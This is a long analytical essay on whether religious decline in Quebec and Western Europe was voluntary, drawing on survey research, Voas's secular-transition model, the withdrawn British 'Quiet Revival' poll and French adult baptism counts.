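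Gélinas (2007), in *La révolution culturelle du catholicisme québécois*, explains how this changed family life. Church marriage courses spread across the province and taught couples to see marriage as a loving partnership rather than an economic arrangement between generations. The courses treated sex within marriage as healthy, gradually placed less weight on motherhood, and came close to promoting the rhythm method of birth control. By the time the Pope ruled against contraceptives, the Church in Quebec had spent decades preparing Catholics to make such decisions for themselves.

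In Gauvreau's account, the youth movements had not intended to empty the churches, and the education bargain of the early 1960s was progressive Catholicism at its best. Two developments then undid it. The first was a revolt against authority throughout the West between about 1964 and 1973. The second, peculiar to Quebec, was that a radical wing of Catholic intellectuals around Dumont came to despise ordinary parishioners' religion as conformism and near-superstition. They wanted the Church to give up its schools, unions and clubs, expecting a purer faith to grow in their place. Ordinary Catholics felt snubbed by the new language and practices, and quietly left. Gauvreau thinks this second development explains why religion suffered more in Quebec than in the United States.

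Behiels objects that a small circle of academics could not have done so much. He thinks class, technology, the rights revolution and competing nationalisms had already weakened the Church at all levels of society by the 1950s, and that the radicals only "added fuel to the fire". Gélinas is more persuaded, but he would give more credit to the Canadian welfare state, Marxism and anticolonial thought. He also suggests that personalism may have failed because of an authoritarian Vatican and a wave of consumerism.

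The evidence is stronger for the early part of the thesis than for its ending. The marriage courses reached many people, but it is hard to know how many parishioners noticed what Dumont's circle thought of them. Even if only the early part is right, much of the push for change came from practising Catholics, which makes Quebec very unlike a country where an atheist government imposed it.

### Church and state moving together

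Tremblay-Auger (2024), in *Institutions and Rapid Religious Reversals*, offers an explanation for the speed of the change. In his theory, Catholic schools, hospitals and charities made Quebecers more religious, and religious voters supported policies that kept those institutions Catholic. He calls this feedback a political multiplier effect. It could also work in reverse. Once public institutions became more secular, people became less religious and voted for institutions that were more secular still.

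He places the initial shock in the 1950s, when the Church's welfare system received little federal money and could not recruit enough staff. This gave the province an opening to build its own system. In the 1960s Quebec moved to a new stable state, with a generous secular welfare system and low religiosity. In the other provinces, church and government depended less on each other, so a similar shock would have done less damage.

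The sequence of events partly fits the theory. In the polls, Mass attendance fell steeply only after 1965, by which time the education ministry had opened. But Tremblay-Auger himself dates the start of the decline to the late 1950s, which agrees better with the bishops' lower figures. The schools fit the theory less well, because they went on teaching Catholicism and so were slow to become secular in the sense it seems to require. The change of staff may have mattered more than the change of lessons, although many former nuns kept the same jobs in ordinary clothes.

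If the theory is right, the government helped cause the religious decline by providing services rather than by making threats. A mother who no longer needed the nuns to teach her children or treat her illness had one less reason to stay on good terms with the parish, though nobody compelled her to leave it. The theory also implies that some of the earlier piety came from the Church's control of essential services.

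### Was churchgoing itself voluntary?

Some Catholic reformers of the time would have agreed that much of Quebec's piety was hollow. They told churchgoers that the routine of Sunday Mass, sacraments and small scruples was often Catholic only in appearance. But they were hardly neutral witnesses. Gélinas remarks that they never expressed affection for the great majority of their fellow Catholics. That left conservatives such as Arès to defend these people, who he thought needed structures and traditions to support their faith.

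The pressure to attend church had limits. If attendance was already as low as the bishops reported, absence was too common to ruin anyone. But if polls showed higher attendance partly because people exaggerated, many who stayed home felt obliged to say they had gone.

A comparison with Catholics elsewhere in Canada also suggests that Quebecers had been under pressure to attend Mass. Catholics were a minority in most other provinces and lived without a Church monopoly, yet by 1975 they were more likely than Quebec's Catholics to attend at least monthly. This difference would be expected if many Quebecers had gone to Mass because it was difficult not to, and stopped when staying away became easy. But the new nationalism could also have produced it, because it affected only Quebec.

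So the collapse of the late 1960s does resemble recovery from coercion in religious practice, but much less in belief. Soviet citizens who hid their faith could express it once it was safe. If Quebec's churchgoers had been hiding unbelief in the same way, many should have declared themselves atheists when the pressure lifted. Instead, most lapsed Catholics went on believing in God for decades, so they seem to have given up an obligation rather than a pretence of belief.

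This weakens Quebec as evidence that voluntary change lasts. To the extent that pressure had filled the churches, people who stopped going were settling at the level of practice they would have chosen all along, so there was no reason to expect them back. But the end of that pressure should have produced a drop and then a plateau, whereas attendance among Quebec's baby boomers kept falling until at least 2005, long after the Church had lost the power to make anyone attend. The later decline is therefore better evidence of voluntary secularization than the collapse of the 1960s.

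### The secularism laws

Quebec has since begun to restrict some religious expression by law. In 2019 the legislature passed the Act respecting the laicity of the State, known as Bill 21. Laicity, from the French *laïcité*, means the separation of state and religion. The law bars public schoolteachers, police officers and other officials in positions of authority from wearing religious symbols at work. To protect it from legal challenge, the government invoked the notwithstanding clause, a section of Canada's constitution that lets legislatures override certain rights.

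Muslim, Sikh and Catholic women teachers were among those who challenged the law, as Inquisitr's *Canada's Supreme Court upholds most of Quebec's Bill 21* (2026) reports. The challengers mostly lost on November 27, 2026. Six of the seven judges considered the use of the override valid, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary, *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). All seven agreed that the province could not ban face coverings for elected members of its legislature, according to CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026). A majority of four held that courts may still declare that such a law conflicts with protected rights, though the court made no such declaration about Bill 21.

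Quebec has since passed two more laws. The first, passed in 2025, concerns laicity in the school system and is coming into force in stages, as RRI Canada's *Reinforcing Laicity in the Education Network* (2026) explains. The second, Bill 9, passed on April 2, 2026. Its official text, *An Act respecting the reinforcement of laicity in Québec* (Québec Official Publisher, 2026), extends the principles of laicity to childcare centres, subsidised private schools and some private health institutions. Christian Legal Fellowship's *Québec passes Bill 9* (2026) notes that the legislature again used the override.

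Bill 9 regulates more than what public employees may wear. Since September 1, 2026, it has banned prayer rooms in universities, colleges and transit agencies, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec prayer restrictions reshape rules at transit agency, universities* (2026). It also bans group religious practice on public roads and in parks unless the municipality grants an exception.

These laws cannot explain the collapse in Mass attendance, which came half a century earlier. Politicians have presented such laws as a continuation of the Quiet Revolution. The minister Jean-François Lisée called an earlier proposal, a charter of values, "the next logical step along the path of secularization" (quoted in Active History's *The religious roots of Quebec secularism*, 2018). But the Quiet Revolution mostly took public institutions away from a dominant Church, whereas these laws restrict individual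 believers. They most affect people whose religion requires visible dress or regular daily prayer, while Catholics who rarely go to Mass don't have to give up anything.

The laws add some compulsion for the people they do affect. A Muslim woman who will not remove her headscarf cannot be hired as a public schoolteacher, which is a career penalty for religious practice, though a far narrower one than East Germany's. She may still worship, join a mosque and teach her children her faith. A fall in religious practice among Quebec's minorities after 2019 would therefore be weaker evidence of voluntary secularization than the earlier decline among Catholics. The Parti Québécois government now plans to extend the ban on symbols to elementary school pupils, according to Global News' *Religious symbols ban for Quebec schoolchildren?*. Pupils could not avoid this ban the way adults can avoid Bill 21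 by working elsewhere, because children have to go to school.

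## Did Western Europe follow the same course?

In Western Europe, as in Quebec, religion declined without governments punishing people for worshipping. In *The Rise and Fall of Fuzzy Fidelity in Europe*, Voas (2009) compared people by year of birth, using the first European Social Survey from 2002 and 2003. In all 21 European countries covered, each generation was less religious than the one before.

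Voas measured religiosity on a single scale combining affiliation, attendance, prayer, self-rated religiosity and the importance people gave to religion. Nearly all the national averages lay between −2 and 2. People born in the early 1980s scored on average one point lower than people born in the late 1920s, and in two thirds of the countries the difference was between 0.88 and 1.27 points. Young Italians were closer in religiosity to older Swedes than to their own grandparents. The decline was therefore similar in size across the continent, but its timing and circumstances varied.

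### The Netherlands

Until the 1960s, many Dutch Catholics and Protestants lived in separate social worlds, known as pillars. A Catholic child went to a Catholic school and might later join a Catholic union, read a Catholic newspaper and vote for the Catholic party. The Church in Quebec had built a similar network, but it had a virtual monopoly among French speakers, whereas the Dutch pillars existed side by side.

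The Dutch pillars began to dissolve in the 1960s. Storm and Voas (2012), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Religious Service Attendance*, used a 2008 survey in which adults described their own religiosity and their parents'. In every generation, Dutch people who were less religious than their parents outnumbered those who were more religious. The gap was widest for people born in the 1950s, who grew up as the pillars were weakening. Storm and Voas, drawing on earlier work by Van Rooden, write that the Netherlands went from one of Europe's most religious countries to one of its most secular in a single generation, while its welfare state expanded.

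Quebec's steep decline also came as the state took over welfare. But the Dutch gave up religious labels much sooner than Quebec's lapsed Catholics, who mostly kept theirs. In 2002, only 29 percent of Dutch people who were neither clearly religious nor clearly secular said they belonged to a religion, although 36 percent of them rated themselves as more religious than not. One possible reason for the difference is that being Catholic in Quebec had meant belonging to the nation, whereas in the Netherlands it meant belonging to one group within the nation.

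Dutch religiosity fell over two generations by an amount within Voas's usual range. The decline was more unusual for its speed than for its size.

### Britain

Historians disagree about whether Britain had a similar break in the 1960s. Callum Brown argued in *The Death of Christian Britain* (2001) that the country kept a strongly Christian culture until about 1963 and then lost it abruptly. He relied heavily on church statistics and on how people described their lives in sources such as magazines and oral histories. Women are central to his account. British culture had long treated piety as a feminine virtue, and when young women stopped building their identities around it, the churches lost the people who had done most to keep families attached to them.

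Others see a long decline. In Storm and Voas's data, even Britons born early in the twentieth century were on balance less religious than their parents, and the rate of loss changed little afterwards. Voas and Crockett (2005) conclude in *Religion in Britain* that the decline is generational. The sociologist Linda Woodhead writes that "no religion" began to rise before there were polls to record it.

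These surveys cannot rule out a sudden break. A woman born in 1930 who stopped going to church in 1965 would appear in the 2008 survey only as less religious than her parents. The two survey series that Voas and Crockett used began in 1983 and 1991, too late to observe the 1960s directly. The evidence for a steady generational decline is therefore strong for recent decades but weaker for the 1960s, the decade in dispute. The 1960s may well have accelerated a decline that was already under way.

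In *A lost generation*, Voas (2018) combined the British Social Attitudes surveys of 2015 and 2016 and found that nearly three quarters of people aged 75 and over identified as Christian, compared with a quarter of those aged 18 to 24. In England, 43 percent of the older group called themselves Anglican, but fewer than 5 percent of adults under 35 did. Fewer than a quarter of those young Anglicans went to church monthly, so only about one in a hundred young adults was an active Anglican.

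Humanists UK's *Non-religion is the new normal* (2026) reports a more recent analysis of the same survey series, which found that six in ten people under 35 have no religion. Humanists UK campaigns for a secular state, but the survey is independent of it. Humanists UK also quotes Voas, who calls the main trend "quiet quitting" in response to recent claims of a "quiet revival".

### Ireland and Spain

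Religion declined later in Ireland and Spain, where the Catholic Church had long held great authority. Ireland was a democracy, but its constitution recognised the Church's "special position" until the early 1970s and prohibited divorce until the mid-1990s. In Spain, Franco's dictatorship made Catholicism the state religion and restricted other faiths. Franco died in 1975, and the 1978 constitution ended the Church's official status.

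Religion then declined faster in Ireland and Spain than in most of Europe. In the 2002 survey, 78 percent of Irish people born before the Second World War prayed every day, compared with just over a quarter of those born since 1965. The share who seldom or never prayed rose from 6 percent to a third. Public worship declined in much the same way, so younger Irish people had not simply replaced church with private prayer. In both countries, religiosity fell over two generations by more than Voas's usual range.

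Religion may have declined rapidly in Spain and Ireland simply because both started from a high level. Across Europe, the most religious countries changed most, and the least religious, especially in Scandinavia, changed least. Storm and Voas point out that where most parents attend church, children have much more room to become less observant than to become more so. Spain's decline could also mean that religion backed by force does not last once the force is gone. But Portugal also had a dictatorship friendly to the Church, until 1974, and its decline was within the usual range, while Ireland's decline was faster than usual without a dictatorship.

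As in Quebec, many people continued to identify with a religion. In the middle group, those neither clearly religious nor clearly secular, 83 percent in Spain and 77 percent in Ireland still said they belonged to one.

### Voas's model of secular transition

Voas argues that these countries are at different points on the same path. He divides each population into religious people, secular people, and a "fuzzy" group in between, using the criteria that Stolz and colleagues later adopted. As a country secularizes, the religious group shrinks and the secular group grows. The fuzzy group first grows and then shrinks, because people stop being religious sooner than they become wholly secular. Most of this change happens between generations rather than within a person's life.

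In the model, the religious and secular shares each follow a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and changes slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Epidemics and the spread of new inventions often follow such curves. The odds of being religious, which are the number of religious people divided by the number of everyone else, change by a constant factor in each period.

Voas starts with a population that is 95 percent religious, 4 percent fuzzy and 1 percent secular, and follows it for 200 years. The odds of being religious start at 19 to 1. For illustration, suppose that they fall to 1 to 1 after a century and to 1 to 19 after two, shrinking by a factor of about 4.4 every fifty years. Suppose also that the odds of being secular start at 1 to 99 and change slightly more slowly, quadrupling every fifty years. Everyone else is fuzzy.

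| Years since the start | Religious | Fuzzy | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 50 | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| 100 | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| 150 | 19% | 42% | 39% |
| 200 | 5% | 23% | 72% |

Voas predicts that the secular group will overtake the religious group after about 130 years and that the fuzzy group will begin to shrink soon afterwards. He reports that the fuzzy group was already shrinking in France, Norway, Sweden, Hungary and the Czech Republic. He therefore considers fuzzy fidelity a temporary stage. Sociologists who see it as a lasting, less organised form of religion would expect the group to stay large.

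The model depends on younger people being less religious because of when they were born, not because of their age. Voas gives several reasons to think this is so. Religiosity falls smoothly with year of birth, without the jumps that marriage, parenthood or approaching death would produce. In Israel, also surveyed, older people were no more religious than younger people, so ageing does not always make people more religious. In repeated surveys, attendance fell in every European country covered during the last three decades of the twentieth century, which ageing alone cannot explain.

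Later work supports his reading. *Modeling Fuzzy Fidelity* simulated the process on a computer and compared the results with nine rounds of the European Social Survey. The simulations also suggested a cohort effect, caused by weaker religious transmission.

### How religion is lost between generations

Voas and Crockett estimate that British parents pass on only about half of their religiosity, whereas parents without a religion almost always pass on their lack of one. Religious belief is no easier to pass on than affiliation or attendance. According to Mark (2016), in *Passing on Faith*, a Church of England research programme similarly found that half the children of churchgoing parents do not attend church as adults.

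Suppose, in line with these estimates, that a child has a 50 percent chance of being religious as an adult if both parents are religious, a 25 percent chance if only one is, and no chance if neither is. A hypothetical town has 100 couples, each with two children. At first 80 percent of the adults are religious, and adults choose partners without regard to religion, so both partners are religious in 64 couples, only one is in 32, and neither is in 4.

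The 64 religious couples have 128 children, of whom 64 grow up religious. The 32 mixed couples have 64 children, of whom 16 grow up religious. The other 4 couples have 8 children, none of whom become religious. That makes 80 religious children out of 200, or 40 percent, which is half the share among their parents. The table shows the same calculation for the next two generations.

| Generation | Religious | Couples with two, one and no religious partners | Religious children |
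|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 80% | 64, 32, 4 | 64 + 16 + 0 = 80 |
| Children | 40% | 16, 48, 36 | 16 + 24 + 0 = 40 |
| Grandchildren | 20% | 4, 32, 64 | 4 + 16 + 0 = 20 |

Only 10 percent of the great-grandchildren are religious. This can happen without anyone in the town losing their faith in adulthood or discouraging religion. By the grandchildren's generation, neither partner is religious in 64 of the 100 couples, so 128 of the 200 great-grandchildren grow up in homes without a religion. Any of them who become religious will be converting rather than returning to a childhood faith.

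Who marries whom doesn't affect the rate of decline here, because one religious parent is exactly half as effective as two at passing on religion. If one parent were less effective than that, mixed marriages would speed up the decline. Conversions would slow it, and if 5 percent of the children of non-religious couples became religious, the religious share would level off at around 8 percent. A similar levelling off may already be happening in Sweden, France and the Czech Republic, where people born in the early 1980s were about as religious as those born in the early 1960s.

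On the S-shaped curve above, the religious share roughly halves every 25 years only near the end of the transition. In the first 25 years it falls from 95 percent to 90 percent, whereas halving would take it below 48 percent. Voas and Crockett's estimate therefore applies to a country late in the transition, and parents in earlier generations must have passed on much more of their religion.

Storm and Voas found that, across the 40 countries in their survey, how often people attended services depended about equally on how often their parents had attended and on how religious their country was. This could explain why transmission worsens. In a devout country, both influences encourage the children of churchgoers to keep attending. As people stop attending, the country becomes more secular, which makes the next generation of churchgoers' children more likely to stop too, even if their parents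 do nothing differently.

Parents do not seem to have lost influence over their children's religious attendance. The link between parents' and children's attendance was as strong for young adults as for people over 60, and as strong in secular countries as in religious ones. But young adults attended less than older people with equally observant parents, so something outside the family was lowering attendance for everyone. About 47 percent of people attended less often than their parents had, and 22 percent more often, but the typical difference was small.

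Many religious parents do not try very hard to pass on their faith. Voas (2018) reports that only 36 percent of Britons who called religion very important to them listed faith among the qualities children should learn at home. The figure was 28 percent among Anglicans who attended church at least monthly. In a 2016 poll of 1,013 British parents, published with Mark's study, 31 percent wanted their children to share their beliefs about God, and 60 percent thought children should make up their own minds. Among churchgoing Christians, 69 percent wanted their children to share their beliefs, though the poll included only about a hundred of them. About a third of all the parents thought technology and social media would influence their children's beliefs more than they themselves would.

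Voas and Doebler suggest that parents have contributed to the decline in religion by giving children more control over their own lives. If so, the decline was voluntary for both generations, because parents let their children decide whether to stay religious and the children chose not to.

### The order in which religion fades

Voas's scale combines several aspects of religion, whereas the 2025 study by Stolz, de Graaf, Hackett and Antonietti separates them into a sequence of participation, importance and affiliation. The study mainly uses data from surveys between 2008 and 2023.

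Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world* (2025) compares older and younger adults in countries at different stages of religious decline. In Senegal, near the start, 78 percent of older adults attend worship weekly, and the share among younger adults is 14 points lower. In the United States, in the middle, younger adults score lower on all three of the report's measures of religion. In Denmark, near the end, 79 percent of older adults still have a religious affiliation, but the share among younger adults is 26 points lower.

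The Western European countries where religion declined earliest are near the end of this sequence. Nuffield College's *New study reveals religion declines across generations in three steps* (2025) reports that generations in the Netherlands now differ only in affiliation, while those in Portugal still differ on all three measures. The researchers also checked the sequence against other surveys in 58 countries.

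To place countries in the sequence, the researchers rank them by how religious they are and treat the ranking as a timeline. Stolz calls this approach "bold" in the University of Lausanne's *The great religious decline* (2025) and credits the idea to Voas. It assumes that Senegal today resembles Denmark in the past and will eventually resemble Denmark today. Some countries may never follow that path. According to the University of Oxford's *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline*, the young in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Niger and Mali are about as religious as the old or more so, which the researchers take to mean that the transition has not begun there. Religious affiliation has hardly fallen in Muslim-majority countries.

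The study's main chart omits Israel and 16 post-communist countries in Eastern Europe. In Israel, many older people are secular immigrants from the former Soviet Union, and many younger people were born to Orthodox and ultra-Orthodox parents. Stolz considers Georgia's religious revival the most spectacular of those in Orthodox and Muslim post-communist countries. He says the Orthodox Church was one of the few institutions that still worked during the crises of the 1990s, and that the new states used it to gain legitimacy.

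If the insecurity of those years caused the revival, a severe crisis could also bring religion back in countries that gave it up voluntarily. Stolz expects decline to continue only under stable conditions, and says that a world war or the destruction of the welfare state could change everything.

### Objections to a single path

Andrew Greeley, an American sociologist and Catholic priest, argued in 2003 that Europe had no common pattern. In his view, religion was growing in former communist countries, especially Russia, shrinking in Britain, the Netherlands and France, and stable in traditionally Catholic countries. He called secularization "a useless theory". Voas replies that countries at different points on a single curve would look just as varied. His model fits both a growing fuzzy group in Greece and a shrinking one in Sweden. Ireland and Spain, which were among the fastest to change,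 also count against Greeley's claim that Catholic countries were stable.

But some countries fit the model poorly. In France, the religious group had shrunk little in recent decades, and the secular group was growing mainly by drawing from the fuzzy group. Denmark had fewer secular people and more fuzzy ones than the model predicts. Austria and Italy were changing more slowly than predicted, and Ireland and Spain faster. The data for each country cover only about sixty years of births, and Voas placed each country wherever it fitted the 200-year curve best. Because the starting date could vary, and the speed could vary somewhat, many kinds of steady decline would fit reasonably well.

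The model fits Quebec less well because it assumes that adults change little, whereas many Quebecers gave up weekly Mass in adulthood within about ten years. It fits Quebec's later losses between generations much better. A similar sudden fall could have taken place in parts of Europe before 2002 without leaving a clear trace in Voas's data.

Other critics think religion is changing rather than declining. The sociologist Grace Davie described Britons as "believing without belonging", and Thomas Luckmann argued that modern people develop more individual forms of faith. Voas and Crockett found that in Britain belief had fallen at the same rate as affiliation and attendance. Voas also found that religion mattered little to most fuzzy Europeans. More than a quarter of them rated it as more important than unimportant only in the most religious countries. Both findings count against Davie and Luckmann.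 But the British finding is also hard to reconcile with the proposed three stages, in which affiliation should fall last, and with Quebec, where belief in God long outlasted Mass attendance.

Another objection is that births and migration could interrupt the decline even if transmission stays weak. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Future of Europe* cites Eric Kaufmann's argument that the future belongs to religious people because of immigration and their larger families. Israel shows that this can happen in a rich country. Voas (2018) notes that British Muslim families are good at passing on their religion. A population could become more devout in these ways without secular families becoming religious again, so the decline among its former churchgoers could continue.

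The cause of the decline also remains uncertain. Voas and Doebler see clear signs of religious decline in 31 of the 36 countries that ranked highest for human development in 2010, which suggests a link with modernization but doesn't show which part of it matters. "It's not so clear why," Voas told Religion News Service, in a report that The Baptist Paper reprinted as *Study argues religion decline worldwide follows predictable sequence* (2025).

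The curve fits countries with very different histories, so a country's place on it cannot show whether its people left religion voluntarily. This is the most serious problem with using the curve to compare voluntary and coerced secularization. Hungary and the Czech Republic, where communist governments had suppressed religion, appear near the secular end alongside Sweden and France, where governments had not. Germany as a whole also fitted the curve, but when Stolz and colleagues separated East from West, they found that the East did not.

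## Has a freely chosen religious decline ever reversed?

Religion has sometimes grown for long periods in countries where nobody had to practise it, and it has recovered from short interruptions. Lasting recoveries after people had drifted away by choice are much harder to find. The two closest historical cases are the growth of American churches after independence and an upturn in Britain after the Second World War.

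### American churches after 1776

Fewer than one in five Americans were active in a church in 1776, according to the sociologists Finke and Stark in *The Churching of America, 1776-2005*. By the early twenty-first century, about six in ten belonged to one. The Washington Post's *THE WAY WE WEREN'T* reproduces their estimates of church membership, which rise from 17 percent in 1776 to 34 percent in 1850, 51 percent in 1906, 59 percent in 1952 and 65 percent in 1995. First Things' *Beyond the Mainline Tale* notes that the population grew from about 3 million to over 23 million between 1776 and 1850. The number of church members must therefore have grown about fifteenfold.

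The starting figure is the least certain. Stark and Finke built it partly from a Carnegie Institution project on colonial churches in *American religion in 1776*. According to The Aquila Report, a few scholars, including Patricia Bonomi, doubt that so few colonists were active in churches. If they are right, the rise was smaller. A separate series from PBS supports the later part of the rise, showing that the share of Americans belonging to a religious organisation grew from 41 percent early in the twentieth century to 70 percent in 1998.

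This growth was large and lasted for most of two centuries, but it probably didn't reverse an earlier voluntary decline. Colonial America was short of clergy, and men still outnumbered women in 1790. The Washington Post reports Stark's explanation that women, churches and schools arrived later. Many colonists had no church to leave. Their ancestors in Europe presumably had parish churches, so later Americans were in a loose sense returning to religion, but distance and a lack of ministers had kept the colonists away. The only fall in Finke and Stark's series is from 37 percent in 1860 to 35 percent in 1870, a decade that included the Civil War. The estimates are so rough that this two-point dip may not be real, and membership had reached 45 percent by 1890.

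The American case shows that religion can grow for generations while a country industrialises, which counts against the idea that modern life always weakens it. It is much weaker evidence that people who have given up religion will return to it. Membership is also a weak measure of commitment, because people can belong to a church without taking part. According to the Aquila Report, church participation peaked in the early 1960s, but in Finke and Stark's estimates membership was still rising in 1995.

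### Britain after the Second World War

The British upturn followed a long decline. Callum Brown, in *The secularisation decade*, estimates that the share of people in church or Sunday school on a given Sunday fell from 40–45 percent in 1851 to about 30 percent in 1900 and 15 percent in 1950. But he believes Britain had a religious boom in the late 1940s and 1950s. In 1956, Sunday school enrolment per head reached its highest level since 1936. Gilley, in a review of *The Death of Christian Britain*, agrees there was a major revival and writes that church membership in 1959 was not far below its peak of 1904–05.

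Most historians who have examined the figures think the upturn was small. Field (2015), in *Britain's Last Religious Revival?*, tested Brown's claim against church records and opinion polls and largely rejected it. He quotes the sociologists Steve Bruce and Tony Glendinning, who found that some measures of church involvement rose after 1945, but none by much. As a share of the population, none came close to its Victorian or Edwardian peak. Another historian, Alan Gilbert, called the recovery minimal even compared with the brief one after the First World War. By Brown's own account, the proportion of people taking communion in the Church of England and the Church of Scotland was only marginally lower at its low points in 1947 and 1948 than at its peaks, so any recovery on that measure was small.

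It is unclear whether churchgoing rose at all, because Brown's estimates skip from 1950 to about 1980, by which time it had fallen to 11 percent. According to Christianity Today, around 1960 two thirds of the population had been baptized as Anglicans, but only 6 percent took Anglican communion on Easter Day.

The upturn ended in 1956 on some measures and by 1959 on the rest. The share of Scottish children enrolled in Presbyterian Sunday schools fell from 39 percent in 1956 to 19 percent in 1973. Church of England baptisms fell from 602 per thousand births in 1956 to about 465 in the early 1970s. Even on Brown's generous reading, the recovery lasted little more than a decade, and the decline that followed was deeper than the one before it.

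Church weddings recovered more clearly. The share of couples marrying in a religious ceremony fell during both world wars and mostly recovered in peacetime. After 1963 it fell again, in peacetime, and kept falling. This would be expected if people resume a habit that outside events interrupted but not one they chose to drop. Another possible explanation is that most children still went to Sunday school in 1919 and 1946, so the churches were still producing young adults who expected a church wedding. By the 1970s they were producing far fewer.

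Brown thinks the decline that began in the 1960s is permanent. He argues that no evidence, and no theory of human behaviour outside religious faith, suggests that the churches will recover. But he was writing only about forty years after the decline began, and the lack of a theory is weak evidence about what people will do over the next forty years.

### The withdrawn "Quiet Revival" report

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity that distributes and promotes the Bible, announced that a recovery had begun. Its report, *The Quiet Revival*, compared two online polls of adults in England and Wales by the company YouGov, with 19,101 respondents in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024. The share of adults who were Christian and went to church at least monthly had apparently risen from 8 to 12 percent, according to Christian Today's *YouGov to repeat ‘Quiet Revival’ study amid scrutiny*. Among people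 aged 18 to 24, monthly churchgoing had apparently risen from 4 to 16 percent, according to Religion News Service's *UK’s Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival*.

The Bible Society withdrew the report on March 26, 2026. Church Times' *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a ‘faulty’* (2026) explains that YouGov had failed to switch on some of the checks that screen out people who live abroad, answer more than once or click at random. YouGov admitted that the sample included "a number of respondents who we can now identify as fraudulent", according to Baptist Times' *Quiet Revival report withdrawn*. The Bible Society said YouGov had repeatedly assured it over 15 months that the data were sound. Voas replied that experts had warned the society about bogus respondents for most of a year, and that it had refused to let other researchers see the data.

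A fairly small number of false answers can make a poll show a religious revival that hasn't happened, because churchgoing is now rare among the young. Suppose a poll has 400 respondents who say they are under 25. Three hundred are genuine, and 12 of them, or 4 percent, go to church at least monthly. The other 100 are fake accounts run by people collecting the small payments polling companies offer, who happen to tick a box for monthly attendance or more on half of them. The poll would find 62 churchgoers among 400 respondents, or nearly 16 percent.

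YouGov's panel was also opt-in, meaning its members had signed up to take surveys. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* argues that such panels are especially unreliable for young adults. In one of Pew's American tests, 12 percent of young opt-in respondents said they were licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine.

Surveys that select people at random found no revival. The British Social Attitudes survey, run by the research centre NatCen, picks households from a list of postal addresses. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) reports that the share of adults in Britain who said they attended a Christian service weekly fell from 8 percent in 2018 to 5 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Among adults under 35, the share was 5 percent in 2018, 3 percent in 2024 and 4 percent in 2025. The Labour Force Survey, which covers more than 50,000 people in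 a typical quarter, measures religious affiliation. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults in that survey who called themselves Christian fell from 54 percent in early 2018 to 44 percent in summer 2025, and from 37 to 28 percent among those aged 18 to 34.

The fall in attendance since 2018 may be somewhat exaggerated, because the British Social Attitudes survey switched in 2020 from face-to-face interviews to online questionnaires, which tend to produce lower figures for churchgoing. But the later surveys all used the same method, and the share of Christians who said they attended weekly barely changed, from 12 percent in 2021, during the pandemic, to 13 percent in 2025. Voas has pointed out that the large denominations' own attendance counts also remain below their pre-pandemic levels.

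The pandemic was also an outside interruption, and it seems to have caused a lasting loss of churchgoers. Lockdowns closed the churches in 2020, and when they reopened, attendance did not recover the way church weddings had after the wars. Weekly attendance among people aged 70 and over fell from 18 percent in 2017 to 9 percent in 2025. NatCen suggests that if some congregations look younger now, it is more likely because they have lost older members. Perhaps some people had been going mainly out of habit and found during lockdown that they didn't miss it.

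The Bible Society still maintains that something real is happening, citing a 106 percent rise in Bible sales over six years and a 35 percent rise in one year in registrations for Alpha, a popular introductory course on Christianity. Teenage and adult baptisms in the Church of England also rose, from 7,800 in 2024 to 8,700 in 2025. These increases are real, but one percent of British adults is more than 500,000 people, so an extra 900 baptisms would not show up in a national survey.

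The society also argues that Christians, though fewer, are becoming more committed. It cites a survey in which half of young Christians attended church monthly, compared with a third of older ones. But a group's average commitment can rise simply because its least committed members leave, without anyone becoming more religious. And in NatCen's data, monthly attendance among Christians under 35 fell from an average of 36 percent in the three years before the pandemic to 27 percent since. Young Christians were slightly more observant than older ones in both periods.

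YouGov agreed to repeat the survey in 2026 with about 13,000 respondents. The Bible Society's chief executive, Paul Williams, said in Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?* (2026) that the new survey would use the same method with all the safeguards working. He expected to publish the results in the autumn, together with a Gallup study of Christianity across Europe, according to Premier Christian News. Neither appears to have come out by early December 2026. Even a positive result would need confirmation from a random sample, because the panel will still be opt-in. The political scientist Sean Westwood has shown that people can easily program AI language models to complete such surveys under several identities without detection. The Bible Society says it will also commission random-sample surveys from other companies.

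Claims of a religious revival among young Americans also rest partly on opt-in polls. Pew Research Center found no clear evidence of one in random samples. Mbah's *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?* reported in November 2026 that Pew's latest research was still inconclusive.

### Adult baptisms in France

The French evidence is stronger because it comes from the Church's baptism counts rather than polls. The Church baptised about 4,000 adults a year between 2015 and 2022. The number then rose to 5,463 in 2023, 7,135 in 2024 and 10,384 in 2025, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026). *Survey finds sharp rise in Catholic identity among young Spaniards* (Colsy, 2026) reports about 13,200 adult baptisms at Easter 2026, along with those of more than 8,000 adolescents.

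Some of this increase may result from the earlier decline. Only people who were not baptised as children can be baptised as adults, and France has more of them every year. If one in a thousand of them asked for baptism each year, adult baptisms would rise without anyone becoming more interested in religion. But the number of unbaptised adults grows slowly, while adult baptisms more than tripled in four years, so most of the increase must come from a greater willingness to convert.

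The decline in infant baptisms is far larger. Heneghan and Watson (2025) give the Church's totals for 2000 and 2023, the last year with official statistics, in *Growing adult baptism does not lift Church from ‘minority’ in France*.

| Age at baptism | 2000 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or under | 380,093 | 170,290 | −209,803 |
| Over 7 | 20,234 | 23,933 | +3,699 |
| All ages | 400,327 | 194,223 | −206,104 |

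For every additional baptism of someone over 7, the Church performed about 57 fewer baptisms of younger children. The increase in adult baptisms came mostly after 2023, but it offset little of this loss. There were about 9,200 more adult baptisms in 2026 than in 2022, roughly equal to the fall in France's infant baptisms from 2022 to 2023 alone.

Converts could still matter if enough joined in every generation. About 800,000 people were born in France each year around 2000. If the Church kept baptising about 21,000 adults and adolescents a year, as in 2026, roughly one person in forty from each of those birth years would eventually join. In the hypothetical town described earlier, even one convert for every twenty children of non-religious couples stopped the decline only after the religious share had fallen to about 8 percent. France may already be near that level, since only 5.5 percent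 of its population now attends Mass at least monthly. So converts might help French Catholicism settle at a low level, but they are too few to restore what it has lost.

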